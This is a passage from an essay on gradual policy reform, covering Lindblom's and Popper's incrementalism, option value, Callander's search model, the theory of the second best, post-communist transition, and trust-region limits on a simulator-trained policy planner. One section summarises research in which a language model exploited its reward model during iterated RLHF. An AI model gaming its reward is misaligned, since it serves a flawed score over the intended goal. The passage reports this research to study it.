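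Kleven calculates the error from the change in the tax rate alone, holding the response constant. If a 10% tax rises to 30%, the fraction in the formula starts at 0.09 but averages about 0.16 over the reform, so the true cost is almost 80% higher than the formula predicts. If a 50% tax on labor income falls to 30%, roughly as it did for high earners in the 1986 US reform, the true gain is about 30% smaller than predicted. The small-reform formula makes large changes look better than they are, whether taxes go up or down. Correcting for a change in the response as well requires an estimate of how the reform alters it, and economists already disagree about its present level.

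The error shrinks quickly for smaller reforms. If the 10% tax rises to only 12%, the formula understates the cost by about 9% of the prediction instead of almost 80%. When responses change smoothly, the predicted effect is proportional to the size of the reform and the error is proportional to its square. The error therefore shrinks faster than the predicted effect, whereas in the worst-case analysis of mixtures the possible gain and error shrank at the same rate. If an analyst has correctly measured the slope of welfare at the status quo, and the slope is positive, a small enough step improves welfare.

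The smoothness assumption is that a small change in policy changes people's behavior only slightly. It fails if a minor tax rise convinces people that larger ones are coming, or prompts a company already considering a move abroad to leave. People may also ignore a change of one point but respond to a change of ten, so that evidence from small reforms understates how they would react to a large one.

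Formulas for optimal taxes have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Kleven points out that the single measured response they seem to need has to be the response at the *optimal* tax rate. An analyst who uses today's response assumes that people would react the same way under a tax system that may be very different. This applies to the Saez formula too, so a planner that matches or beats it in a simulator provides no evidence about behavior far from the status quo.

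## Incrementalism in policy reform

Political scientists and philosophers argued for incrementalism, or changing public policy in small steps, well before economists worked out formulas for small tax reforms. Its best-known defense is "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom compares two ways of making policy. In the first, officials settle their goals and then compare every way of reaching them. In the second, which he called successive limited comparisons, they compare the existing policy with a few others that differ slightly from it, adopt one, and repeat the process later.

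### Why Lindblom and Popper preferred small steps

In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) applied this method to public budgets. A comprehensive comparison is limited by what people can grasp and remember, and by what information they have. The US federal budget filled 2,000 pages, and the committee hearings on it many thousands more. Officials who consider only small changes can ignore everything that stays the same.

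Computers weaken half of this argument. An optimizer can compare millions of tax schedules, but more computing power doesn't provide information about schedules that have never been tried.

Lindblom also argued that small steps help people with different values to agree. Few people can say how much inflation they would accept in return for lower unemployment until they face a choice between specific policies. Legislators can all support a sales tax for different reasons, without first agreeing on how to weigh their goals. But someone has to give a simulated planner a welfare function before it can start. Officials who disagree with that function can still judge the planner's proposal by their own values, which is easier if the proposal changes only a few things.

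Lindblom admitted that incremental analysis leaves out important consequences, but thought other people would notice them. Suppose a president plans to expand the highways to strengthen defense and reduce congestion. Toll-road authorities will defend their profits when the plan reaches Congress. Years later, churches may notice that people go driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back. *Assessing incrementalism* finds the same idea in the 1959 essay, where Lindblom wrote that every important interest has a watchdog. This seems too optimistic about people with little political influence, such as children or recent immigrants.

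The philosopher Karl Popper put more weight on learning from mistakes. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means reforming single institutions, such as unemployment insurance, to remove society's worst evils. Popper's reformer moves step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved" (quoted by Econlib). If a small reform fails, it does limited damage and its designers have a fair chance of finding out why.

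In *We can work it out*, Alexander (2024) reviews Popper's case against rebuilding a whole society at once. Popper argued that rebuilding would take generations and hurt many people, so the leaders would need dictatorial power, and their successors might prefer another plan. He also said that we have too little experience with planning on this scale to know enough to do it. Alexander objects that people could gain the experience by trying, but accepts Popper's conclusion because the Soviet Union did try, with enormous effort, and failed.

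Learning from small steps can be slow. Suppose tax revenue varies by about 2% a year for reasons unrelated to policy. A reform that raises revenue by 4% stands out by two standard deviations after one year. A reform that raises it by 0.5% needs 64 years to stand out as clearly, because halving an effect quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. Comparing many regions can shorten the wait, but a very small reform may never produce usable feedback.

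### The value of being able to turn back

The fall of communism in eastern Europe made the speed of reform an urgent question for economists. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) compared gradual reform with a "big bang", in which the government changes everything at once, when the outcome is uncertain. A government that starts with part of a reform can learn from it and reverse it at lower cost if the results are bad. Economists call the benefit of deciding later with better information an option value.

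Suppose a reform has two parts, and the complete reform is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a permanent loss of 120. Introducing the first part alone causes a loss of 10 through disruption, but it also reveals whether the complete reform will succeed.

| Strategy | Result if the reform works | Result if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts at once, with no way back | 100 | −120 | −10 |
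| Both parts at once, reversed on failure at a cost of 80 | 100 | −80 | 10 |
| First part alone, reversed on bad news at a cost of 20 | 90 | −30 | 30 |

The gradual strategy beats the reversible big bang if

$$(1-p)\,(K_{\text{both}}-K_{\text{first}})>D$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $K$ is the cost of reversal and $D$ is the cost of disruption. Here the left-hand side is $0.5\times60=30$, well above 10. If reversing the whole reform cost only 35, the left-hand side would be 7.5 and the big bang would be better.

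The first part also has to be informative. If it reveals nothing, the government loses 10 from the disruption and then faces the same gamble as before, which is worth 10, so the gradual strategy is worth zero on average.

Dewatripont and Roland also conclude that gradual packages may be easier to start, and that each reform should create supporters for the next. Roland (2001) explains in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics* why the popular parts should come first. Suppose the first reform turns out to give most voters a gain of 40 that will last only if they accept a second reform, which brings a loss of 30. They will accept the second reform to keep a net gain of 10. If the government starts with the painful reform, voters may reverse it before they see any benefit.

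These two advantages of gradual reform conflict. The option to turn back is most valuable when turning back is easy, but a reform gains political momentum when voters would lose something by reversing it.

Some steps can't be reversed. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi) studies irreversible decisions such as adopting a new technology. Acting now helps everyone learn sooner, while waiting allows a better-informed choice. People who decide separately ignore the value of what others learn from them. Regions considering an untested tax are in a similar position, since each would prefer a neighbor to try it first.

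### How far to search and when to stop

In *Searching for Good Policies*, a draft of an article published in 2011, Callander (2008) works out how far voters should move from a policy whose outcome they know. Voters know which direction should improve the outcome and by how much on average, but actual outcomes follow a Brownian motion, a random path like that of a share price. A policy's outcome is therefore harder to predict the further the policy is from the known one, and a change may make things worse.

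Let $g$ be the gap between the present outcome and the one that voters want. Moving policy by a distance $d$ is expected to close the gap by $\mu d$, but it adds a variance of $\sigma^2 d$. Voters dislike the square of the gap, so they choose $d$ to minimize

$$(g-\mu d)^2+\sigma^2 d$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $g-\mu d=\sigma^2/2\mu$. Callander calls the right-hand side $\alpha$. If the gap is no larger than $\alpha$, voters keep the status quo. Otherwise they move just far enough to bring the expected gap down to $\alpha$. This is a penalized problem like the simulated planner's, with a penalty of $\sigma^2$ per unit of distance from the status quo.

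Suppose unemployment is two percentage points above target. Each point of wage subsidy should lower it by half a point and adds one to the variance of the outcome, so $\alpha$ is 1. The best subsidy is two points, which has an expected loss of $1+2=3$, compared with 4 under the status quo. A subsidy of four points would hit the target on average, but its expected loss would also be 4 because of the added variance.

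What voters do next depends on the result:

- **The gap is between 0 and 1 (a 26% chance).** They keep the new subsidy.
- **Unemployment falls below target (24%).** They keep the new subsidy if the result is close enough to the target. Otherwise they try something between the old and new policies.
- **The gap is between 1 and 2.5 (36%).** They raise the subsidy further.
- **The gap is above 2.5 (14%).** They return to the old policy and never experiment again.

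In the last case, the search gets stuck. If the gap rose to 3, for example, the next experiment would need another four points of subsidy and have an expected loss of 5, so voters would prefer the old loss of 4. They know a perfect policy exists, but looking for it is too risky. The published version, *Searching for Good Policies* (Callander, 2011), stresses that policy can get stuck at arbitrarily bad outcomes. This is more likely because voters in the model care only about the present, but it can also happen when voters give some weight to the future.

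The model supports Lindblom's claim that uncertainty grows with distance, but not the conclusion that every step should be small. If unemployment were ten points above target, the best first move would be a subsidy of 18 points. Small steps become best later, when voters have tried policies on both sides of the target. Uncertainty is lower between two known policies than beyond them. If the two policies are two points apart, the variance is 0.5 halfway between them and 1 at one point beyond either.

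Policymakers may also learn more from bold experiments. From 1979 to 1982, the US Federal Reserve tried to steer the economy by targeting growth in the money supply. The results were mixed, but Callander cites the economist Benjamin Friedman's view that the experiment was so informative because it was radical.

Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up better than the advice to take small steps. *Incrementalism* (2015) concludes that the criticism remains largely sound. Callander notes that an earlier formal analysis by Jonathan Bendor also found the incremental strategy deficient.

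### Inertia and status quo bias

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that incrementalism encourages inertia. Dror thought small changes are enough only if present policies work fairly well and both the problems and the means of solving them change slowly. Harding University's *Incrementalism and Implementation* adds that small steps may fall short of growing needs. It also lists weaknesses that Lindblom conceded, including that the method can miss excellent policies that no series of small steps would reach.

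Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)* reports that Lindblom replied in 1979 that a fast series of small steps can change more than an occasional large one. For example, a benefit that rises by 2% a year is 22% higher after ten years, more than a single 10% increase in the same decade would achieve. But speed leaves less time to observe the results of each step, and the modesty statistic shows that repeated changes in one direction can alter people's expectations and make forecasts unreliable. The reply also doesn't help if governments do nothing. *Lindblom's lament* points out that he paid little attention to this possibility, although the status quo has a strong hold on policymakers.

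The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise called mixed scanning, in which a government occasionally reviews its basic direction and makes small changes in between. He compared it to using two cameras, one that covers the whole sky in little detail and another that zooms in on areas the first shows to be interesting. A simulator could serve as the wide-angle camera by suggesting rules far from the status quo that deserve a real trial. But the simulator is least reliable for those rules, so a high simulated score would be a reason to investigate a rule, not to adopt it.

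In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test for status quo bias. Under this test, someone who thinks that both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad should explain why the present level is best, or at least why the change itself would do harm. Without such an explanation, there is reason to suspect bias.

A person who opposes both a higher and a lower tax rate might argue that past governments already adjusted the rate to suit the economy, or that any change has transition costs. Callander's model gives a third explanation. When the gap is smaller than $\alpha$, voters reject changes in both directions because the added risk outweighs the expected benefit. They can prefer the status quo because they know its outcome, even if they don't think it is the best policy.

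The same reasoning can justify a penalty proportional to distance, but a penalty much heavier than the uncertainty warrants would make the planner fail the reversal test. A penalty on the *square* of the distance always allows some movement if the slope of simulated welfare isn't zero, because the penalty on a small enough step is less than the gain in simulated welfare.

Knowing more about the status quo can be a poor reason to keep it if the government never tries anything else. Manski warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that privileging the status quo can prevent a society from learning whether new policies are better. He studies a remedy called adaptive diversification, in which a planner gives different people different treatments and adjusts the share receiving each as results come in. This resembles mixing a new rule into the old one, except that real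 outcomes determine how the mixture changes.

### Reforms that work only together

In 1967, Sweden switched overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right. Moving a tenth of drivers first would have caused chaos. When the parts of a reform depend on each other this strongly, a partial reform can be worse than both the old system and the new one.

Alexander compares such problems to climbing in a mountain range. A reformer who only walks uphill will probably end on a minor peak, because reaching a higher one means going down first. Alexander recommends tackling connected problems together and accepting temporary losses, and gives Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and Clement Attlee's postwar reforms in Britain as examples. This requires knowing where the higher peak is. Popper doubted that anyone knows enough for this, and a planner that relies on a simulator may mistake a simulation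 error for a better policy.

Even an obvious improvement can do harm while other problems remain. This follows from the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. They showed that if one condition for an ideal economy can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

Suppose a monopoly pollutes. Each unit costs 20 to produce and does 60 of damage, and when output is $Q$, buyers will pay $100-Q$ for one more unit. The monopoly restricts output to keep its price high, which also limits the pollution. The government can break up the monopoly, tax each unit by the amount of damage it does, or do both.

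| Policy | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 40 | 0 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 80 | −1,600 |
| Monopoly, pollution tax | 10 | 150 |
| Competition, pollution tax | 20 | 200 |

The same two small reforms can succeed or fail depending on their order. Breaking up the monopoly before taxing pollution does serious harm, but taxing pollution first makes both steps improvements.

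A simulator that leaves out pollution shows a gain of 40 from one more unit of output, but the true effect is a loss of 20. Even the smallest step towards competition therefore lowers welfare, so limiting how far a policy can move from the status quo doesn't help. A real trial could reveal the mistake if someone measured the pollution.

One way to find out whether the parts of a package work together is to introduce all of it in a small area.

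### The evidence from China and eastern Europe

China began its market reforms in 1978 and often tried them in a few places first. Under its dual-track system, a factory still had to deliver its planned quota at the planned price but could sell anything extra at the market price. Buyers who depended on cheap supplies kept them, and factories gained a reason to produce more.

Many governments in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union freed most prices at once and privatized quickly. Roland contrasts the thinking behind this, often called the Washington Consensus, with a view that emphasizes uncertainty, experiments and institutions. Supporters of the Washington Consensus wanted to act quickly while the political opportunity lasted and make the reforms irreversible. Roland prefers the other view and argues that doing so could lock a country into a bad outcome.

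Several outcomes surprised economists. Output fell sharply after governments freed prices, Russia's economy kept declining, and company insiders ended up owning much of what governments privatized, while China grew for two decades. These surprises are good evidence that experts could not predict the effects of very large reforms, which is the premise of the case for caution. They are much weaker evidence that slower reform would have worked better in eastern Europe.

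Critics of that inference point to different starting conditions. Most Chinese workers were farmers who could move into new businesses, but most Soviet workers already had jobs in state enterprises that needed restructuring. China's government also kept firm political control, while several eastern European governments were collapsing. Poland freed most prices in January 1990 and did better than many slower reformers. Incomes in much of eastern Europe have since moved closer to the European Union average, although the prospect of membership gave these countries ready-made laws and a strong reason to continue reforming.

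Classifying countries by how fast they reformed is also difficult. Poland freed prices quickly but was slow to privatize large firms, while Russia privatized many of its firms within a few years. Countries with better institutions may have found rapid reform easier, which makes it hard to separate the effect of speed from the effect of institutions.

Economists also disagree about whether partial reform blocks further progress. One common argument for a "big bang", in which all reforms happen at once, is that the winners from a partial reform will defend their gains against the next step. Another is that no reform works without the others. Roland points out that these arguments conflict, because if a half-reformed economy can't last, it has to move forward or back, and the winners can't keep it where it is.

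### Steps in the world and steps in a simulator

Incrementalism depends on trying each step in the world before choosing the next, but a distance limit inside a simulator doesn't require this. In the wage-subsidy example, suppose a government raises the subsidy by ten points, one point at a time, and observes unemployment after each change. Before each step, uncertainty about the next outcome has a standard deviation of one point. If a planner takes the same ten steps in a simulator, nobody observes a real outcome between steps. Uncertainty about the final result then has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the same as for a single ten-point change.

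Real trials also expose effects that nobody thought to include in the official figures. The owner of a toll road or a bankrupt business, for example, can complain about a harm that was left out.

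## Choosing how far to go and when to move the anchor

A government that anchors a planner still has to decide how far the planner may move from the status quo policy. A tight limit gives up real improvements, while a loose one lets the planner exploit the simulator's errors. A made-up example shows how to weigh these two risks.

Let $d$ be the size of a reform, with zero for the status quo. The simulated yearly gain in welfare is $4d-d^2$, but the simulator overstates it by $kd^2$, where $k$ is either 0 or 3 with equal chance. The true gain is therefore

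$$G(d)=4d-(1+k)\,d^2$$

| What the government chooses | $d$ | True gain if $k=0$ | True gain if $k=3$ | Average | Gain forgone if the simulator was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest simulated gain | 2 | 4 | −8 | −2 | 0 |
| Largest change that can't do harm | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Highest average gain | 0.8 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.44 |
| Best worst case | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.375 | 2.25 |

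Choosing the step with the highest simulated value loses 2 on average, which is worse than doing nothing. The average of the two possible curves is $4d-2.5d^2$, which peaks at $d=0.8$. The lower curve, $4d-4d^2$, peaks at $d=0.5$ and falls back to zero at $d=1$.

Penalizing squared distance leads to the same cautious choices. Subtracting $1.5d^2$ from the simulated gain and maximizing the result gives $d = 0.8$, and subtracting $3d^2$ instead gives $d = 0.5$. The right penalty weight is therefore the average value of $k$ for a government that cares about the average result, and the largest value of $k$ for one that cares only about the worst case.

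The answer also depends on how much the government trusts the simulator. If it thought the chance of $k=3$ was only 10%, a reform of size 1.54 would have the highest average gain, but it would lose 3.3 if the simulator turned out to be wrong. Maximizing the average gain keeps the reform within the harmless range only if the chance of $k=3$ is at least one in three.

### When the slope is wrong

The example assumes that the simulator is right about the slope of welfare at the status quo. As the reform gets smaller, the error $kd^2$ shrinks faster than the gain $4d$, so a small enough step is always an improvement.

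Suppose instead that the simulator overstates the gain by $bd$. The true gain is then $(4-b)d-d^2$. If $b$ is 1, the reform is still worthwhile, and its best size is 1.5. If $b$ is 5, a reform of 0.1 loses 0.11 and a reform of 0.01 loses about 0.01, so the government should move the other way, to $d=-0.5$. Whenever $b$ exceeds 4, every step in the proposed direction does harm, and limiting the distance can't turn the loss into a gain. The polluting monopoly in the last section was such a case, because the simulator left out damage that began with the first extra unit of output.

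If $b$ is equally likely to be 0 or 5, moving a distance of 0.75 gives the highest average gain, with the government either gaining 2.44 or losing 1.31. Doing nothing gives the best worst-case result. So a government needs evidence that the direction is right before it chooses how far to move, and this evidence should come from the effects of real reforms near the status quo.

### Brainard's principle and its exceptions

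Economists know the case for smaller moves from monetary policy. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) studied a policymaker who wants to close a gap of size $x$, such as inflation above its target. One unit of policy closes the gap by $m$ on average, but the effect is uncertain and has variance $\sigma^2$. The policy with the lowest expected squared gap is

$$r=\frac{x}{m+\sigma^2/m}$$

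If inflation is two points too high, and a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers it by one point on average, with a standard deviation of half a point, the best rise is 1.6 points. If the effect were known exactly, the best rise would be 2 points. The cautious formula of Montiel Olea and colleagues extends this rule to several targets.

Only some kinds of uncertainty justify this caution. As Barlevy explains in *Policymaking under uncertainty* (2009), a stronger policy makes the outcome more variable when its own effect is uncertain. Uncertainty about other influences, such as oil prices, is the same whatever the policymaker does, so it doesn't change the best policy. Similarly, in the reform example, the best sizes would not change if the simulator overstated welfare by the same amount under every rule.

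Barlevy also works out the policy with the best worst case when the policymaker knows only a range for the effect. If the range includes both helpful and harmful effects, the policymaker should do nothing, as with a slope that may be wrong. If the whole range is helpful, the policymaker should act as if the effect were at the middle of it. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore change the policy a lot. The policymaker offsets the whole gap if the effect is between 0.1 and 1.9, but does nothing if it is between −0.1 and 2.1, even though both ranges have the same middle. Near this switch, the two policies have almost the same worst case but very different results otherwise, which is a good reason not to choose a reform by its worst case alone.

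Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, summed up the case for caution by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps" (quoted by Banque de France). But uncertainty sometimes justifies stronger action. One of Barlevy's examples is a problem that may or may not last. Suppose a disturbance is equally likely to keep 50% or 90% of its size from one year to the next, and the government must decide in advance what share of last year's disturbance to offset. Offsetting 82% gives the lowest average loss. This is above the 70% midpoint because reacting too weakly to a lasting problem does more damage than reacting too strongly to a brief one. A pension deficit that might keep growing could justify a larger reform for the same reason.

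Uncertainty about a trade-off has a mixed effect. If lowering inflation might reduce output more than expected, a policymaker who chooses the policy with the best worst case protects output more firmly and lets inflation vary more.

Caution can also fail because people anticipate it. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023) show that when a central bank responds weakly, people's inflation expectations move away from its target. The bank can easily end up acting as strongly as it was first reluctant to, without bringing inflation back to the target. It would often do better to commit to ignoring its own uncertainty. The same might happen with a pollution tax. If companies expect the government to keep the tax low, they won't invest in cleaner equipment, and the small first step will seem to show that the tax doesn't work.

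### Setting the width in practice

A government has to estimate the possible values of $k$, and the most direct evidence is the record of past reforms. An analyst can fit the simulator to data from before each reform, predict the result, and plot the prediction error against the size of the reform. In the example, if $k$ is 3, the error would be 0.75 for a past reform of size 0.5 and 3 for one of size 1. Large reforms therefore provide much more evidence about how far from the status quo a simulator remains accurate, but most countries have had only a few of them. The record is also selective, since governments mostly enact reforms they expect to work.

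Disagreement among simulators can also guide how far to go. If one analyst's simulator has $k=0$ and another's has $k=3$, their predictions differ by $3d^2$, which is 0.75 at a size of 0.5 and 12 at a size of 2. Subtracting half of this difference from the average prediction as a penalty gives $4d-4d^2$, the worst-case curve. A planner can use this to guard against the worst case without a chosen distance limit, as long as one of the simulators is right. If both leave out the same effect, their predictions agree and the penalty disappears.

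*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty about a model in a similar way. The learner explores with a new policy and keeps a running total of the harm done. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then returned to a conservative older policy. If the sum exceeds a budget, it uses the older policy instead. As real data arrive, the uncertainty shrinks and the learner falls back less often. Applying this to public policy requires an older rule that the government can return to at any moment.

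The third method is to train the planner with many penalty strengths and compare the results. Yu and colleagues tried five on a robot task in which the policy learned from demonstrations succeeded 30% of the time. With the weakest penalty, the policy collapsed even in simulation. With a penalty ten times as strong, the robot learned a dangerous strategy. The strongest penalty preserved the original policy's failures. A penalty one-tenth as strong as the strongest raised real-world success to 60%, while their support constraint achieved 100%.

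Finding the best strength required running the policies on a real robot. A government can't enact five tax codes to compare them, but a sweep inside the simulator is still useful. In the tax office example, the share of frozen accounts jumped from 1.4% to 65% when the penalty weight fell from 2 to 1. A jump like this means the optimizer has found something far from the existing rule. It may be a real improvement, but the analyst should find out what it is before loosening the penalty further.

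### How much the exact width matters

Studies of simulated robots suggest that the trust region's width only needs to be roughly right. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) varied a trust-region target in four tasks and found strong results for most values above 0.1, with little difference between 0.35, 0.5 and 0.66. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), success rates changed smoothly with the KL budget in every task. That study also tested two ways of enforcing a budget of 0.1. The actual divergence stayed close to the budget when the limit was built into the policy's own training objective, but with a separate penalty it drifted well above 0.1 and success fell.

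This evidence is of little use for judging simulator exploitation, because these methods learn in the same environment that produces their scores. When the reward is real, a loose limit does less damage and a penalty can simply lower the score. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) reports scores in a simulated lunar landing game for PPO, a standard learning method that already limits each update. PPO scored 175 to 185 without an extra penalty and 74 to 132 with various extra penalties. These figures come from only four runs each, but they match the example's $k=0$ case, in which caution only reduces gains. More broadly, the study finds that learning can become unstable if the penalty is too small and can be held back if it is too large.

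A more relevant test makes the simulator wrong by a known amount. Kargar and Kyrki (2024) did this in *COSBO* with two simulated walking robots. They used recorded data from the target robots and a simulator that had the robot's mass or length wrong. In the mildest cases, the simulator used half or one and a half times the true mass or length, and in the most extreme, a tenth or three times. Their method uses the simulated data but lowers its value estimates for simulated actions that are unlike the recorded ones. It did better than three established methods even in the most extreme cases.

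One reason may be that the simulator had a small role. The researchers started it from a recorded situation and ran it for a single step, so errors could not build up as they would over ten simulated tax years. They also didn't vary how cautious the method was, so we can't tell from the results how the best width changes as a simulator gets worse. In the reform example, the best size for the average falls only from 0.8 to 0.5 if the larger possible value of $k$ doubles from 3 to 6, while the simulated optimum stays at 2.

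### Moving the anchor after a reform

A limit on distance is much less of a drawback if the government can move the anchor. To re-anchor, the government adopts a reform, observes its results, uses them to recalibrate the simulator, and measures the next change from the new rule.

Suppose the government in the example adopts the reform of 0.8 and sees a gain of 2.56. It then knows that $k$ is 0 and can move to 2, where the gain is 4. If it sees a gain of 0.64 instead, it knows that $k$ is 3 and moves back to 0.5, where the gain is 1. The average gain from then on is 2.5 a year, compared with 1.6 for a government that stays at 0.8.

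Going straight from 0.8 to 2 assumes that the simulator has the same error everywhere. The government could more cautiously assume that a good result confirms the simulator only up to 0.8, and that beyond this point it may again overstate the gain by 0 or 3 times the square of the new distance. The best next step is then 0.48, which brings the reform to 1.28. If the results keep confirming the simulator, each step covers 40% of the remaining distance to 2. After three reforms the size is 1.57 and the gain is 3.81, about 95% of what the government could have gained by trusting the simulator completely. Each step follows a real result, unlike in the drift inside a simulator described earlier.

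Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi measured something close to re-anchoring with language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a small language model was trained to score highly on a reward model, which was itself trained on ratings of the language model's answers. After each round, the researchers collected new ratings of the latest answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. A much larger reward model supplied the ratings in place of humans, so the researchers could compare the measured score with the "true" one.

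In the first round, true scores fell below zero once the KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round this no longer happened, because the reward model had been trained on the kinds of answers it had previously overrated. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after the fourth. Retraining the reward model on ratings from all rounds worked clearly better than using only the latest ones.

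Results also depended on which model each round started from. Restarting from the original model was most reliable, but it limited how far the model could improve. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, divergence built up from round to round. That model exploited its reward again in the second round and never recovered; its average true score was zero or below in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of old and new models gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover.

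A government can restart from the original policy without repealing the last reform, by working out its next proposal from the old law with a simulator fitted to all the data collected since. A reform that made things worse then doesn't become the new anchor just because it is in force.

### Testing each new anchor

A government could also require every new rule to pass a test before it becomes the anchor. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents such a test for policies trained in a simulator. The current policy stays in use and produces real records, which the test uses to estimate how much harm a candidate would do. The test gives more weight to records that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. The candidate replaces the current policy only if a cautious upper estimate of its harm is below a fixed limit. A bad simulator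 may yield poor candidates, which wastes data, but it can't weaken the safety guarantee.

The method also limits the total risk of mistakes across all its tests. If each of 20 independent reforms has a 5% risk of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one mistake is 64%. Tangri and Calliess therefore divide one total risk among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the total, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. Their full method wastes less of the total, because the share of a test that approves a policy carries over to the next test.

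The method was tested on three simulated tasks, such as steering a robot around hazards, using training simulators that were deliberately too optimistic. Over 20 runs of each task, it stayed within its allowed total risk of 10% and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method with a similar test was safe but barely improved on the starting policy. Constrained policy optimization, which learned directly in the real environment, earned the most reward but often broke the harm limit. A method that penalizes disagreement among simulators was also safe, but its penalty had to be tuned for each task.

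The main drawback is the amount of data required. The two robot tasks had a budget of 10 million real time steps. The test also doesn't work for a deterministic policy, which is true of several earlier methods as well.

A fixed limit on harm caps the total loss from a series of reforms, whereas comparing each rule only with the last one does not. If every reform may be up to 1% worse than the rule it replaces, 20 reforms can lower welfare by 18% without breaking the requirement. A government that re-anchors should therefore keep the original policy's results as a floor.

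### Slow results, a changing economy and irreversible steps

Re-anchoring takes time, and very small steps make it slower. Suppose the yearly gain in the reform example varies with a standard deviation of 1 for reasons unrelated to the reform. After a reform of size 1, the two possible values of $k$ imply gains that differ by 3, so one year of results is enough to separate them by two standard deviations. This takes just over a year at size 0.8, about seven years at 0.5, and 114 years at 0.25. Halving the reform multiplies the wait by 16, because the difference between the two gains shrinks with the square of the reform's size, and the number of years needed grows with the inverse square of that difference. The government that chose 0.5 for its worst case would therefore need about seven years to find out whether it could have done more.

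Other results are slow whatever the size of the reform. A change to schools or pensions may take decades to show its full effects. If a government still moves the anchor every year, it is again taking steps without evidence. With a limit of 0.8 a year, measured from last year's rule, a planner would reach the simulated optimum of 2 in the third year. If results take five years to arrive, the planner would get there before anyone knew whether the true gain was 4 or −8. The anchor should stay at the last rule whose results are known, and all changes since then should count towards the limit.

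The economy also changes without reform. In *Playing the long game*, Panetta, the governor of the Bank of Italy, argues that trade fragmentation and new technology can alter structural relations in the economy, including how monetary policy works. An old rule can therefore end up far from the data, and a simulator needs recalibrating even if the law stays the same. This conflicts with the lesson from language models to keep all the old data. A compromise is to keep old records but give them less weight. Drift also makes it harder to tell what a reform did, so comparing with regions that didn't adopt it is more informative than comparing with the year before. Tangri and Calliess say their guarantee doesn't cover changing conditions.

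Some steps can't be undone, which adds the option value discussed in the last section. Suppose the government learns $k$ after one year but can then only increase the reform, not reduce it. If it starts at 0.8 and $k$ turns out to be 3, it is stuck with a yearly gain of 0.64 instead of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later years together count nine times as much as the first, and the best first step falls from 0.8 to about 0.54. A first step of 0.5 avoids this risk, because the government would want to go at least that far whichever value $k$ takes. When only part of a reform is irreversible, it makes sense to keep that part small and test the rest on a larger scale.

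### A budget for the total distance

A government can limit both the size of each step and the total distance from the original policy. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, defines caution as a smaller cumulative response, as opposed to the same response spread over a longer time. In these terms, reform is cautious only if the total distance is limited, since a limit on each step just makes it gradual.

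A total budget protects against harms that the results don't include, because nobody measures them or because they come too late. If the government observed everything that mattered, it wouldn't need a total budget, because it could use each round of results to decide whether to take the next step. In the example, if the simulator is right, a total budget of 1 would stop the reform at a gain of 3. That means giving up 1 a year, which is worthwhile only if there is a serious chance of hidden harm.

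The budget shouldn't be permanent. One sensible arrangement is to let the planner move freely within it and to require a separate decision, such as a parliamentary vote or an outside review, to extend it. The reviewers should look for different kinds of evidence from the planner's, such as complaints, court cases and health records. The budget should apply to the direct distance between the current rule and the original one, because adding up the steps would penalize a government for reversing a mistake.

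### When the status quo does harm

Anchoring measures reforms against the existing rule, so the harm that rule already does never counts as a loss. When a reform fails, people can see the failure and blame someone for it, but those who would have gained from a larger reform may not know it.

In the reform example, a government that starts with 0.8 and never moves again forgoes an average of 0.9 a year, from the second year on, compared with one that re-anchors. A government that starts with the full reform of 2, and corrects it after a year, loses an average of 3.6 more in the first year than one that starts with 0.8. By the end of the fifth year, the two losses are equal. The comparison changes completely if a failed reform can't be reversed, because the loss of 8 would then recur every year. The example supports a careful first step, but also deciding in advance when to review it, because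 inertia can otherwise make a temporary anchor permanent.

A worse status quo justifies a larger first step. If the slope at the status quo is 12 instead of 4, the step size with the highest average gain rises from 0.8 to 2.4, and even a step of 3 can't do harm. A penalty adjusts to the steeper slope automatically, whereas a limit fixed at 0.8 would produce an average gain of 8 instead of 14.4. Taking the larger step requires good evidence that the slope is steep, since a simulator that exaggerates the harm of the status quo would also produce a steep slope.

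The averages also don't show who is harmed by too much or too little caution. In Dane County, for example, an unnecessary violence flag harms people awaiting trial, and removing flags would harm victims of crime if it turned out to be a mistake, but neither group chose the weights.

Suppose that in the reform example, the gain of $4d$ goes to people whom the present rule keeps poor, and better-off people bear the cost of $(1+k)d^2$. If a euro counts twice as much for the first group, the reform size that is best on average doubles to 1.6. Without this weighting, a reform of that size loses 3.84 if the simulator is wrong, so a requirement to do no harm even in the worst case would block it. The width of a trust region is therefore partly a judgment about whose losses matter more, and people who do well under the present rule have an interest in keeping it narrow.

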